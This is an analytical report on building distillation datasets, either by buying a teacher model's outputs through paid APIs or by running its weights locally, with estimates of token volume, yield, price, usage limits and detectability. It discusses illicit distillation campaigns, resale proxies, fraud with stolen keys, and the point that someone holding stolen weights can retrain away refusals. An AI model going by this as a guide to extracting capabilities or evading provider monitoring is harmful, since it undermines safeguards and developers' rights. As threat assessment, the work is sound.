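# Building distillation datasets through paid APIs or from the model's own weights: cost, volume and detectability

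## Distillation corpora and the two ways to get one

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher is a large language model, which produces text in reply to a written prompt, someone sends it thousands or millions of prompts, saves the replies, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. The saved collection of prompts and replies is called a distillation corpus.

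In the application programming interface (API) route, a builder who has no copy of the teacher buys its outputs through a paid, metered service that lets outside software send requests to a company's model. In the local route, a builder who has the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, runs the teacher on their own hardware. Both routes produce the same kind of file, but they differ in what the file costs, how fast it grows and who can see it being built. These differences matter when judging how much harm a theft of weights would do, because a good part of what a thief might want from a model is already for sale.

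A small example shows what goes into the file. Suppose the prompt is: a train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45, so how long is the journey? The teacher replies that 14:10 to 16:10 is two hours, that 16:10 to 16:45 is another 35 minutes, and that the journey therefore takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The builder stores prompt and reply together as one training example. In training, the student receives the prompt and, at each point in the reply, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training program then adjusts the student's weights slightly, so that the piece the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. For a prompt x and a reply made of pieces y₁ to yₙ, it lowers the sum

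−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where q is the student's probability. One example changes almost nothing. Tens of thousands of worked problems can shift the student toward the teacher's way of solving them, including on problems that the corpus never contained.

Distillation does not use the teacher's internals, and the student must already be a fairly capable model. Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* therefore treats distillation as one step in a longer training process, able to speed up or replace some of the other steps but not to copy an entire model.

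The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which aimed to compress large, slow models into small ones that were practical for Google to deploy, and which credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. On a standard test of handwritten digits, its small network made 146 errors when trained without a teacher and 74 when trained with one, compared with 67 for the large network that taught it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a paying outsider could copy a model through its query interface. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, and reproduced one on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. These were small classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories. *Alpaca*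 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) provided an early, cheap example for language models in March 2023. It started with 175 tasks written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more with answers, for less than $500. Training a small Meta model on the result took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the student won 90 times and the teacher 89, though the judges were five of the project's own authors and the tasks were mostly everyday ones such as writing emails.

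### Weights, tokens and reasoning traces

Training sets a model's weights, which determine how the model responds. According to Toner, the weights file for a leading model is several terabytes. Inference, which means computing an output from the weights and an input, runs on accelerators, chips designed to do very large numbers of multiplications in parallel.

Language models process text as tokens, which may be short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. In English, a thousand tokens is roughly 750 words. Providers charge by the token for both input and output.

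Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which the model works through a problem before answering. In the train example, the trace might contain a first attempt at the subtraction, a note that the minutes need care, and a second attempt. A trace can be many times longer than the answer. It is attractive as training data because it gives the student the steps as well as the result, so providers often hide it or return only a summary.

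### Ordinary and unauthorised distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google distils larger Gemini models into its Gemini Flash models to offer customers something faster and cheaper, as Toner notes. Academic researchers distil commercial models too, and the companies largely accept this as long as nobody is building a competitor. The US government also accepts some distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against "industrial-scale" distillation by companies based in China, but the same document called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", according to Kobie (2026) in *What is AI distillation?*. A White House memo of April 2026 expressed the same view of distillation through lawful access, according to TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*.

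The technique is the same in every case, and the difference is permission, which usually depends on the contract. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses, OpenAI assigns customers ownership of the output they buy but forbids them to use it to develop models that compete with its own products. The agreement does not define "compete". It makes two narrow exceptions: customers may train models that classify or organise data, provided they keep those models to themselves, and may customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. Consumers face similar rules. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also forbid extracting output by automated means, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids consumers to use its services to develop competing products, including AI models. For Anthropic's business customers the clause, as ConductAtlas records it, bars training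 competing models "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Such restrictions are not new, and Taori and colleagues gave OpenAI's terms as one of their reasons for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca.

Providers can bar a laboratory from access entirely because of its location or ownership. OpenAI allows use only in countries on its list. Anthropic sells no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A laboratory under such a ban breaks the rules with any request, regardless of how it intends to use the output.

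Distillation can also involve fraud, through accounts in false names, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys (the passwords that identify a paying customer's software). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities without authorisation, and adds that fraud typically makes it possible. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, one of them of more than 151 million exchanges, fit that description. The contracts cover much more. For example, a start-up that pays with its own card, under its own name and from a permitted country, then trains a rival chatbot on a few thousand replies, has still distilled without authorisation, even though it committed no fraud.

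It is less clear how far the law goes beyond contract. Toner describes the known cases as breaches of terms of service, and says only that recreating a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

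API terms do not apply on the local route, where legitimacy depends on how the holder obtained the weights. The developer owns them, and if it publishes them, anyone may download them subject to the licence. If the weights were stolen, the theft is the serious wrong, and it precedes any data generation.

### The API route

Anyone who builds a corpus through a paid API needs an account. OpenAI requires accurate account information and forbids customers to resell access or trade API keys, so in principle it can trace each request to a known customer. The provider also measures usage and bills for it, so a corpus twice as large costs about twice as much.

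The account also has a usage limit, which caps how much one customer can send, receive or spend in a given time, so a customer cannot get unlimited speed just by paying more. OpenAI's definition covers limits on users, messages, tokens and throughput (the number of tokens processed per second or minute), and OpenAI forbids customers from configuring the service to avoid these limits.

If the request passes these checks, the provider runs the model on its own accelerators. The customer writes the prompt and chooses among the available settings, which may include the reply's maximum length and randomness. Separate programs may screen the prompt and the reply and block either one. The customer usually receives the final text with the reasoning trace removed or shortened.

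The provider also keeps a record of customers' content. OpenAI reserves the right to use this content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and it can suspend an account that breaks the agreement. It promises to delete a customer's content within thirty days of the contract ending, but it may retain content that violated its restrictions, which include the ban on training competitors. The record is valuable because it covers many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that once, but only someone who can see all the accounts together can notice tens of thousands of variations coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

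Some buyers never deal with the provider. They go through a resale proxy, also known as a transfer station, which resells access through accounts it controls. According to Anthropic, operators of these proxies often save the conversations that pass through them and sell the transcripts, so a laboratory can buy part of a corpus ready-made. The provider still logged the original requests, but under account names that reveal little about the final user.

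### The local route

Someone who has the weights first needs hardware to run the model. The model has to fit in the accelerators' memory, and at several terabytes it will not fit in one. The chips that Taori and colleagues used to train Alpaca had 80 gigabytes each, so holding each terabyte of weights would take at least thirteen of them. Newer chips hold more, but the holder of a leading model still needs a cluster, software to spread the model across it, and people who can keep it running. There is no charge per token, but the holder pays for accelerators and electricity whether the chips are busy or idle.

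Someone who holds the weights controls every setting, including the system prompt, the randomness, the output length and the number of attempts at each problem. They also get the full reasoning trace with each answer, since the model has to generate it anyway. No external filter screens the outputs, and no provider logs the requests. The model will at first keep any refusals its developer trained into it, but the holder can retrain the weights.

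The holder also gets the probabilities. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. An API customer typically sees the pick and perhaps a few of the runners-up, while the holder of the weights sees the whole distribution. Hinton and colleagues built their method on this extra information. A model that recognises a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between those two wrong answers carries information about how the model groups things. To make such small numbers count in training, they divided the model's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities,

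pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where a larger T gives a flatter distribution. In one experiment they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number in the finished student, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having never seen one.

The figure from that result does not carry over to language models, and neither does the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that copying some kinds of classifier took up to 100 times as many queries when the service returned only labels. A classifier gives one label per query, whereas a language model's reply contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, each drawn from the teacher's distribution. If p is that distribution and q is the student's, training on sampled text lowers −log q(y) for each sampled token y. Averaged over many draws, this loss approaches −Σ p(y) log q(y), which can be computed in one pass if the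 full probabilities are available. Full probabilities therefore reduce the number of samples needed without changing what the student is trained to match. Using them directly also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, or a way to translate between their vocabularies.

People who have the teacher's weights train a student, instead of using the teacher itself, mostly for the reason Google had in 2015. A very large model is expensive to run, and a smaller one that handles most of the same tasks can serve far more users on the same chips. A laboratory may also want to add the teacher's skills to a model it already has, with its own design and software built around it.

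### What to count

The comparison between the routes depends on how many tokens of text the student needs, how much money they cost to produce, how long that takes, and who can notice. For a given number of tokens, the time depends on usage limits on the API route and on the throughput of the available accelerators on the local route.

Token counts cause the most confusion because published figures measure different things. Providers count suspected distillation in exchanges, each consisting of one request to the model and its reply. Bills and hardware needs depend on the tokens processed, which include the generated tokens that the model writes. The student trains only on kept tokens, which are those that survive the builder's filtering. The yield is the share that survives.

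The number of exchanges a provider reports doesn't determine the size of the corpus. If a provider reports a million exchanges and each reply is a short answer of 200 tokens, the teacher generated 200 million tokens. If each reply includes a long reasoning trace and comes to 10,000 tokens, it generated 10 billion. With a yield of one in four, the corpus holds 50 million tokens in the first case and 2.5 billion in the second. The joint advisory of September 2026 gives both units, "billions of tokens across millions of interactions" in MeriTalk's summary, but those ranges allow anything from a couple of tokens per interaction to several hundred thousand.

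Some exchanges add nothing to a corpus directly. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade answers against a rubric. Such grades serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic also describes laboratories collecting tasks for their own models to practise on. These laboratories need the questions and may never train a student on the teacher's answers. A single software job can take dozens of exchanges, each sending much of the earlier text back to the model, so the number of exchanges and the bill both rise much faster than the number of finished examples.

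Alpaca is a rare case where different ways of counting the dataset give nearly the same number. According to Tatsu Lab's documentation, each of the 52,000 records in the data file has a unique instruction, an optional input such as an article to summarise, and the output from text-davinci-003. The 52,000 figure counts the records kept, not the requests made to produce them.

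## Training reports and experiments: how much data a student model needs

Published distillation corpora range from about a thousand examples to more than eight trillion tokens. The size depends mostly on what the builder wants the student to learn. A model that already has a good deal of mathematical knowledge can learn to reason carefully and at length from a small set of worked problems. Learning to use software tools over a long task takes much more text, and replacing part of the web text used in pretraining takes even more.

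### Reasoning sets of a thousand to a million examples

The smallest well-known datasets, s1 and LIMO, each contain about 1,000 difficult problems that researchers picked by hand. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train the smaller models distilled from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and reports the most systematic public test of dataset sizes in between.

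The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they built a set of 31,600 examples, trained the same student on it (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters, or weights) and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. They changed one step of building the set at a time and kept whichever version scored best.

Scores rose strongly as the team scaled its recipes from 316 examples to 31,600. It then built a set of 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in coding and 100,000 in science. The resulting student solved 53% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 38% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. On the 2024 competition, students trained on the project's successive sets scored 14% with 17,000 examples, 29% with 114,000, 61% with a million and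 69% with 1.2 million. The last step added only about a fifth more examples, so much of its gain must have come from a better recipe. A competing Nvidia model, trained on 3.9 million examples and then with reinforcement learning, scored 2.1 points lower than the final student on average across twelve tests.

With the number of examples held equal, the student's average score was 17.2 points higher when it trained on the best source of coding questions than on the worst. It scored 41.3 with examples from the two best sources and 36.4 with the same number spread over sixteen sources. Neither a paid account nor a copy of the weights supplies good questions, so finding them takes much the same work on both routes.

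Asking the same question many times worked about as well as finding new questions. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen answers per question, so 1.2 million examples need only about 75,000 questions.

Their most surprising result is that QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, taught better than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 9, 8 and 23 points higher on three of the tests. Students of QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 whether it answered the coding or the mathematics questions, while students of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 42.3 with coding questions and 41.6 with mathematics questions. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only about 30. So the strongest available model is not necessarily the best one to distil. The experiment covers only three teachers and one small student, though, and a larger student might learn more from the stronger teacher.

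The number of examples is a poor guide to the number of tokens, because teachers differ in how much they write. *Compress-Distill* (2026) collected 283,335 correct reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. The traces averaged about 600 tokens on simple arithmetic and 6,900 on graduate-level science. Multiplying trace counts by average lengths gives roughly 700 million tokens for the whole dataset. On one set of algebra questions, Qwen3.5-397B used 3,427 tokens per correct answer, about three times the 1,166 used by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B.

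Almost any research group can afford a small distillation dataset. For *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), researchers bought 12,865 examples from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for $1,661.63. Someone who wanted only a few thousand examples would probably gain little by stealing the weights.

### Post-training sets for assistants and agents

Post-training turns a model that can continue text into one that follows instructions, solves problems and uses tools. Post-training datasets for a general-purpose model are much larger than those for reasoning alone. Nvidia has disclosed its own datasets in unusual detail.

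NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (2026) lists dozens of post-training datasets with their teachers. The largest include 2.1 million science problems with solutions by gpt-oss and Kimi-K2, 1.9 million mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 615,000 coding-agent tasks by gpt-oss-120B. Most of the teachers have published weights, so NVIDIA can run them locally without stealing the weights. Its reports show what a developer chooses to generate when it controls the teacher.

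*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a 550-billion-parameter model, gives enough detail to estimate the total in tokens. Fine-tuning, which here means training on finished examples, used 204,800 sequences of up to 294,912 tokens and then 19,200 sequences of up to 515,000. If every sequence was full, that comes to about 70 billion tokens. The teacher models wrote less than that, because the figure includes prompts, tool results and any repeated examples.

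Agents account for much of the growth. An agent reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again over many steps, so the record of one task, called a trajectory, can hold tens of thousands of tokens. The table draws on the sets already mentioned and on three other works. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used ordinary chat with reasoning traces. *TrajLong* (2026) gives token counts for several of Nvidia's public agent sets. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Nvidia collection.

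| Set | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with reasoning (*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*) | 536,258 | 0.91 billion | 1,700 |
| Exam questions with reasoning (*Compress-Distill*) | 283,335 | 0.70 billion | 2,500 |
| Customer-service agent (*TrajLong*) | 278,880 | 1.22 billion | 4,400 |
| Tool calling (*TrajLong*) | 707,052 | 3.80 billion | 5,400 |
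| Web search agent (*TrajLong*) | 5,968 | 0.15 billion | 25,000 |
| Mixed agent tasks (Singhal and colleagues) | over 1 million | 39.4 billion | up to 39,000 |
| Software engineering agent (*TrajLong*) | 5,115 | 0.31 billion | 60,000 |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because the first two rows include only or almost only text the student learns to write, while the agent rows also include instructions and tool results. Even so, a software trajectory is more than twenty times as long as an ordinary reasoning example.

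Singhal and colleagues also measured the effect of additional agent data. Their fine-tuning set holds about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They trained a student with 30 billion parameters for either 33 billion or 100 billion tokens. The longer run raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, from 57.1% to 59.7%, and its score on a multilingual version from 48.6% to 55.9%. They report that the gains had nearly levelled off at 100 billion tokens.

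In another experiment, they added a training stage of 100 billion tokens before fine-tuning, once with agent trajectories as 10 to 15% of the text and once with none. Including the trajectories raised scores by 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.5 on the multilingual version and 6.6 on a test of command-line work. They kept the share small because heavy early training on such text can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, a limit that would apply even to a builder with unlimited access to a teacher.

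### Synthetic pretraining text

Pretraining is a model's first and longest training stage, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Developers now use other models to write part of that text, usually by having them rephrase web pages in formats such as tutorials or questions and answers. The input is then about as long as the output, whereas in reasoning data a short question produces a long reply.

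*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, generators and source texts by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination, then used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. NVIDIA lists 416 billion tokens of synthetic web text and 390 billion of translated web text. In the largest case, described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, made up of about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 800 billion of code.

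Small models generated at least part of these volumes. NVIDIA generated its 416 billion tokens with Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It also has a 40-billion-token set of competition mathematics from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Rephrasing a web page doesn't need a leading model, and anyone can download a small one. A thief could use stolen weights to write a trillion tokens of pretraining text, but these examples suggest that most of it wouldn't need the leading model.

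### A scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula that predicts how well a student will perform from its size, its teacher and the amount of data. They trained models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The text came from English web pages, not from the teacher, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

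They measured success by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next in text it has not seen. Lower is better. For a student with N parameters trained on D tokens, the fitted law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's cross-entropy, L_T is the teacher's, and L₀ is what the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The law matched the measured results to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

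The formula adds a penalty for imperfect imitation to the teacher's own loss. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows and as it trains on more tokens, but more data reduces only the B term. Once that term is small beside A/N^α, another hundred billion tokens barely reduce the student's loss, and only a larger student helps.

The middle factor describes how well a student can imitate its teacher. As the teacher's loss falls far below what the student could reach alone, the square bracket approaches 1 and L_T^(−c₀) keeps growing, which increases the imitation penalty. Beyond some point, this increase outweighs the benefit of a better teacher and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It is consistent with the finding that QwQ-32B was a better teacher for a small student than DeepSeek-R1, but that experiment used text rather than probabilities, so the cause may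 be different.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain number of tokens, which increases with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A thief and an API customer both meet the second condition, since somebody else paid to train the teacher. For each token, training the student still takes compute equivalent to about three of its forward passes (a forward pass is one run of a model over its input), and the teacher must run one forward pass. The compute for a pass grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so running a teacher more than three times as large as its student takes more compute than training the student.

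The law covers only fairly small models that predict general web text, and it assumes full access to the teacher's probabilities. It can't be used to estimate how many reasoning traces a leading laboratory would need to improve a model it has already trained.

### Training on text or on full probabilities

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) explains that a builder who can only sample a teacher's outputs normally fine-tunes the student on the text. A builder who has the teacher's weights can also use its full probabilities.

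In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, researchers ran Qwen3-4B over 536,258 existing chat examples to get its probabilities at 906 million positions. The examples came from a public dataset, so the teacher didn't need to have written them. Someone with stolen weights could do the same with any text, including text the teacher would never have written itself.

Qwen3 has a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens, so storing the full probabilities at every position in that corpus would take more than 100 trillion numbers. Builders either compute the probabilities while the student trains, which means keeping the teacher running, or store only the largest few at each position.

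The direct way to measure what a student loses by learning from text alone is to train two students on the same teacher-written tokens, one with the teacher's full probabilities and one without, and compare their scores. Busbridge and colleagues instead compared students that learned from a teacher's probabilities with students that learned from human-written web text. Their results show that probabilities can save tokens in pretraining, but don't measure the disadvantage for someone who buys reasoning traces as plain text through an API. The success of the text-only sets above suggests that this disadvantage isn't crippling.

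### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher scores it, whereas in the methods described so far the student learns from text it didn't write. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The current student answers a question, and at every position in the answer the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token given what the student has written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the updated student answers new questions.

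Take the train journey from 14:10 to 16:45 again, and suppose the student writes "2 hours 55 minutes". If the student gave "55" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score at that position in one common version is

log 0.001 − log 0.5 ≈ −6.2,

and training makes "55" less likely. Where the teacher thinks a token twice as likely as the student did, the score is about +0.7. The student gets a correction at the exact place where it went wrong. In a corpus of the teacher's own solutions this particular mistake might never appear, so the student would have no example of how the teacher reacts to it.

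This version needs only one number per position, the teacher's probability for the token the student generated. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the lightest and most common form. A richer form compares the two models' probabilities for the student's few most likely tokens. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses sixteen. It applies the method to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, with student-generated passages of up to 512 tokens.

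According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia used the method with more than ten specialised teachers, which it had trained for software, web search, office work and other fields. The teachers scored the answers of a single student. Each training batch contained 1,024 prompts, with one student answer of up to 192,000 tokens for each. The teachers could therefore have to score nearly 200 million tokens per batch, although typical answers would be shorter. Each batch changed the student slightly, and the updated student generated new answers for the next batch.

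The method is easier for builders who can run the teacher freely. Chat APIs normally don't return probabilities for text the customer supplies. Even if an API returned the teacher's top candidate tokens, they might not include the ones the student was considering. The builder also can't buy the data once and store it, because the useful text changes as the student learns, so the builder has to query the teacher throughout training. An API customer can send the student's attempts for grading or correction, but usually gets back a single judgement or a rewritten answer, not a score for every token.

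Recent work suggests this advantage is somewhat smaller. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared the standard method with one in which the student writes its answers once, before training. Constantly producing new answers was often unnecessary and could do harm, especially when the teacher and student were poorly matched. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also notes that a student's text can drift so far from anything the teacher would write that the teacher's scores become unreliable. If a fixed set of student answers is enough, the builder needs the teacher for one scoring run instead of for weeks. But that run still requires the teacher's scores for supplied text, which are available to someone who holds the weights but not to an ordinary API customer.

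### How yield multiplies the tokens

Disclosed corpora contain only the replies that builders kept, so the teacher had to generate more text than they contain. If builders keep one reply in eight, the teacher must generate 8 billion tokens to produce a corpus of 1 billion, assuming kept and discarded replies have the same average length.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on another Nvidia model, describes several cases where the company generated many more outputs than it kept. For each question about long documents, Nvidia generated eight reasoning traces, found the answer most of them agreed on and kept the shortest trace that reached it. For each financial question, it generated five answers and had a larger model choose one, then removed questions that could not be answered from the documents. The remaining 366,243 pairs must have required at least 1.8 million answers. For customer-service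 conversations, it ran sixteen simulations of each scenario and kept the successful ones, but discarded scenarios where all sixteen succeeded or all sixteen failed.

Yields can be much higher when the only test is whether the output has the right form. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write short explanations of 2,674 answers for a small dataset. The first attempt produced 1,915 usable explanations and retrying the failures produced 493 more, so 3,433 requests yielded 2,408 explanations, or 70%. Singhal and colleagues removed only about 1% of the trajectories in an early version of their agent dataset, mostly because the agent had not finished. They had already moved the best trajectories to a separate set, so the low removal rate reflects modest standards as well as good data.

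The number of usable examples also depends on what the corpus is for. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) lists a set of 57,380 correct answers, which the researchers obtained by sampling a mathematics teacher model eight times per problem. The same project had saved 239,592 attempts while training that teacher. Keeping one correct attempt per solvable problem leaves 10,897 examples. Only the teacher's developer has saved attempts like these, so a thief who copied only the finished weights would have to generate new ones.

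Licences can matter as much as quality when filtering training data. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia started with a public collection of more than 97,000 research trajectories and kept about 21,700, because it removed examples whose sources it could not use commercially. A builder who ignores licences would keep those examples too.

It is not clear that strict filtering of answers helps. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and tried several ways of selecting half of them for training. Random selection gave an average score of 41.6, selection by a GPT model that checked the answers gave 40.0, and training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. In the other subjects, they saw no gain large enough to justify discarding data, so they left answer filtering out of their final recipe. Filtering may have added little because the questions had already been strictly selected and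 a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning. Agent data has more need of filtering, because a trajectory can succeed by looking up the solution or repeat the same failing edit for hours. Nvidia filters out both kinds.

When the yield is low, the API customer pays for many discarded answers, and the holder of the weights spends accelerator time generating them. When it helps to sample sixteen answers and keep one, the holder of the weights can do so without sending a provider the same question sixteen times.

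### Anthropic's unpublished experiments

Anthropic has made the most direct claim about how many exchanges an illicit campaign needs. In September 2026 it wrote that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved agentic work and tool use, coding and data analysis, and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it had caught were collecting. It added that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

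Anthropic did not publish the number of exchanges, their length, the teacher, the student or any scores. "Fewer" is also hard to interpret, because the campaigns in the same document range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million. If Anthropic needed fewer exchanges than the smallest campaign, its result would resemble the public findings on reasoning sets. If it needed fewer than only the largest, the claim would barely narrow the range of possible dataset sizes. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that the campaigns were harmful. The claim is plausible given the public experiments, but it can't be used to set a minimum size for a useful corpus.

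### Three reference corpora

To compare prices and speeds, we need both routes to produce datasets of the same size. The sizes below are assumptions loosely based on the disclosed corpora. They include tokens that are later filtered out, because the builder pays for those too.

| Reference corpus | Exchanges | Input tokens | Output tokens | Average exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million | 1 billion | 8 billion | 1,000 in, 8,000 out |
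| Medium | 150 million | 750 billion | 300 billion | 5,000 in, 2,000 out |
| Large | not fixed | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | equal input and output |

The small corpus represents a serious reasoning set. It has more exchanges than the 800,000 samples behind DeepSeek's distilled models, but fewer than the 1.2 million in Guha and colleagues' set. Its 8,000-token replies are longer than the averages in *Compress-Distill* and suit difficult problems. If one in eight replies were kept, a billion output tokens would remain, about as many as in the chat set of *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*.

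The medium corpus is about the size of the largest campaign Anthropic has disclosed, but its token counts are assumed. It mixes short requests with agent work. Singhal and colleagues' trajectories average about thirty tool calls, so if every exchange were one step of such a job, 150 million exchanges would cover about five million jobs. Agent work alone would need more input than the table allows, because the average request carries nearly 20,000 tokens in a 39,000-token trajectory that resends all earlier text at each step. The 300 billion output tokens are three times the amount of training at which the gains of Singhal and colleagues' student model were running out, so it would be enough to keep about one in three.

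The large corpus represents synthetic pretraining text, with about twice the output of FinePhrase and an eighth of what DatologyAI generated for Arcee. It has as many input tokens as output tokens because the generator reads a page and writes a version of similar length. The number of exchanges depends on page length and would be a billion at 1,000 tokens per page.

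## Price lists and usage limits: the cost and time of buying the data

At the full price of the most capable public models, the small reference corpus costs about $330,000, the medium one $18 million and the large one $48 million. Providers charge half as much for jobs that can wait, and using a somewhat weaker model halves the cost again. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit spending on their largest standard accounts to $200,000 a month, so buying the small corpus would take a month or two, and buying either of the others would take years.

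### Prices in December 2026

Providers quote prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and stored, so a new request that begins with the same text costs less. In batch processing, the customer submits a large set of requests at once and collects the replies later.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Batch input | Batch output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
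| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $0.025 | $1.50 | $0.125 | $0.75 |

Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work and Fable for the hardest technical jobs (*Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs the same as Fable. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol each cost 20% less than their predecessors (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Prices can also rise suddenly. Google Cloud gave customers back half of what they spent on Gemini 4 Carbon until 30 November, so the price of a corpus from that model doubled when the offer ended.

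Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a standard 50% batch discount across Claude models, and TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same discount for OpenAI's model. Batch processing suits distillation well because nobody is waiting for the answers. OpenAI also sells a two-hour processing window at 30% off and an eight-hour window at 40% off.

Google Cloud also sells open-weight models by the token, on a separate price list. Buyers can download the weights instead, so a seller can't easily charge much more than it costs to run the models.

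The amount of text in a token varies by model. Anthropic warns that its newer models may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than its older ones. The same page can therefore cost different amounts on two models with identical per-token prices.

### Paying for hidden reasoning

Providers bill for the reasoning trace even when the customer never sees it in full. Google Cloud labels its output price "response and reasoning", and *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, reports that Claude's output price also includes thinking. According to TrustList, customers can't avoid the charge on GPT-6.2 Astra by turning reasoning off, because the API rejects requests that try to do so.

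Willison asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at a high reasoning setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum setting. At $40 per million output tokens, those sums would buy about 2,900 and 22,000 tokens. The second drawing was more detailed, so its code may have been longer, but most of the extra tokens were probably reasoning.

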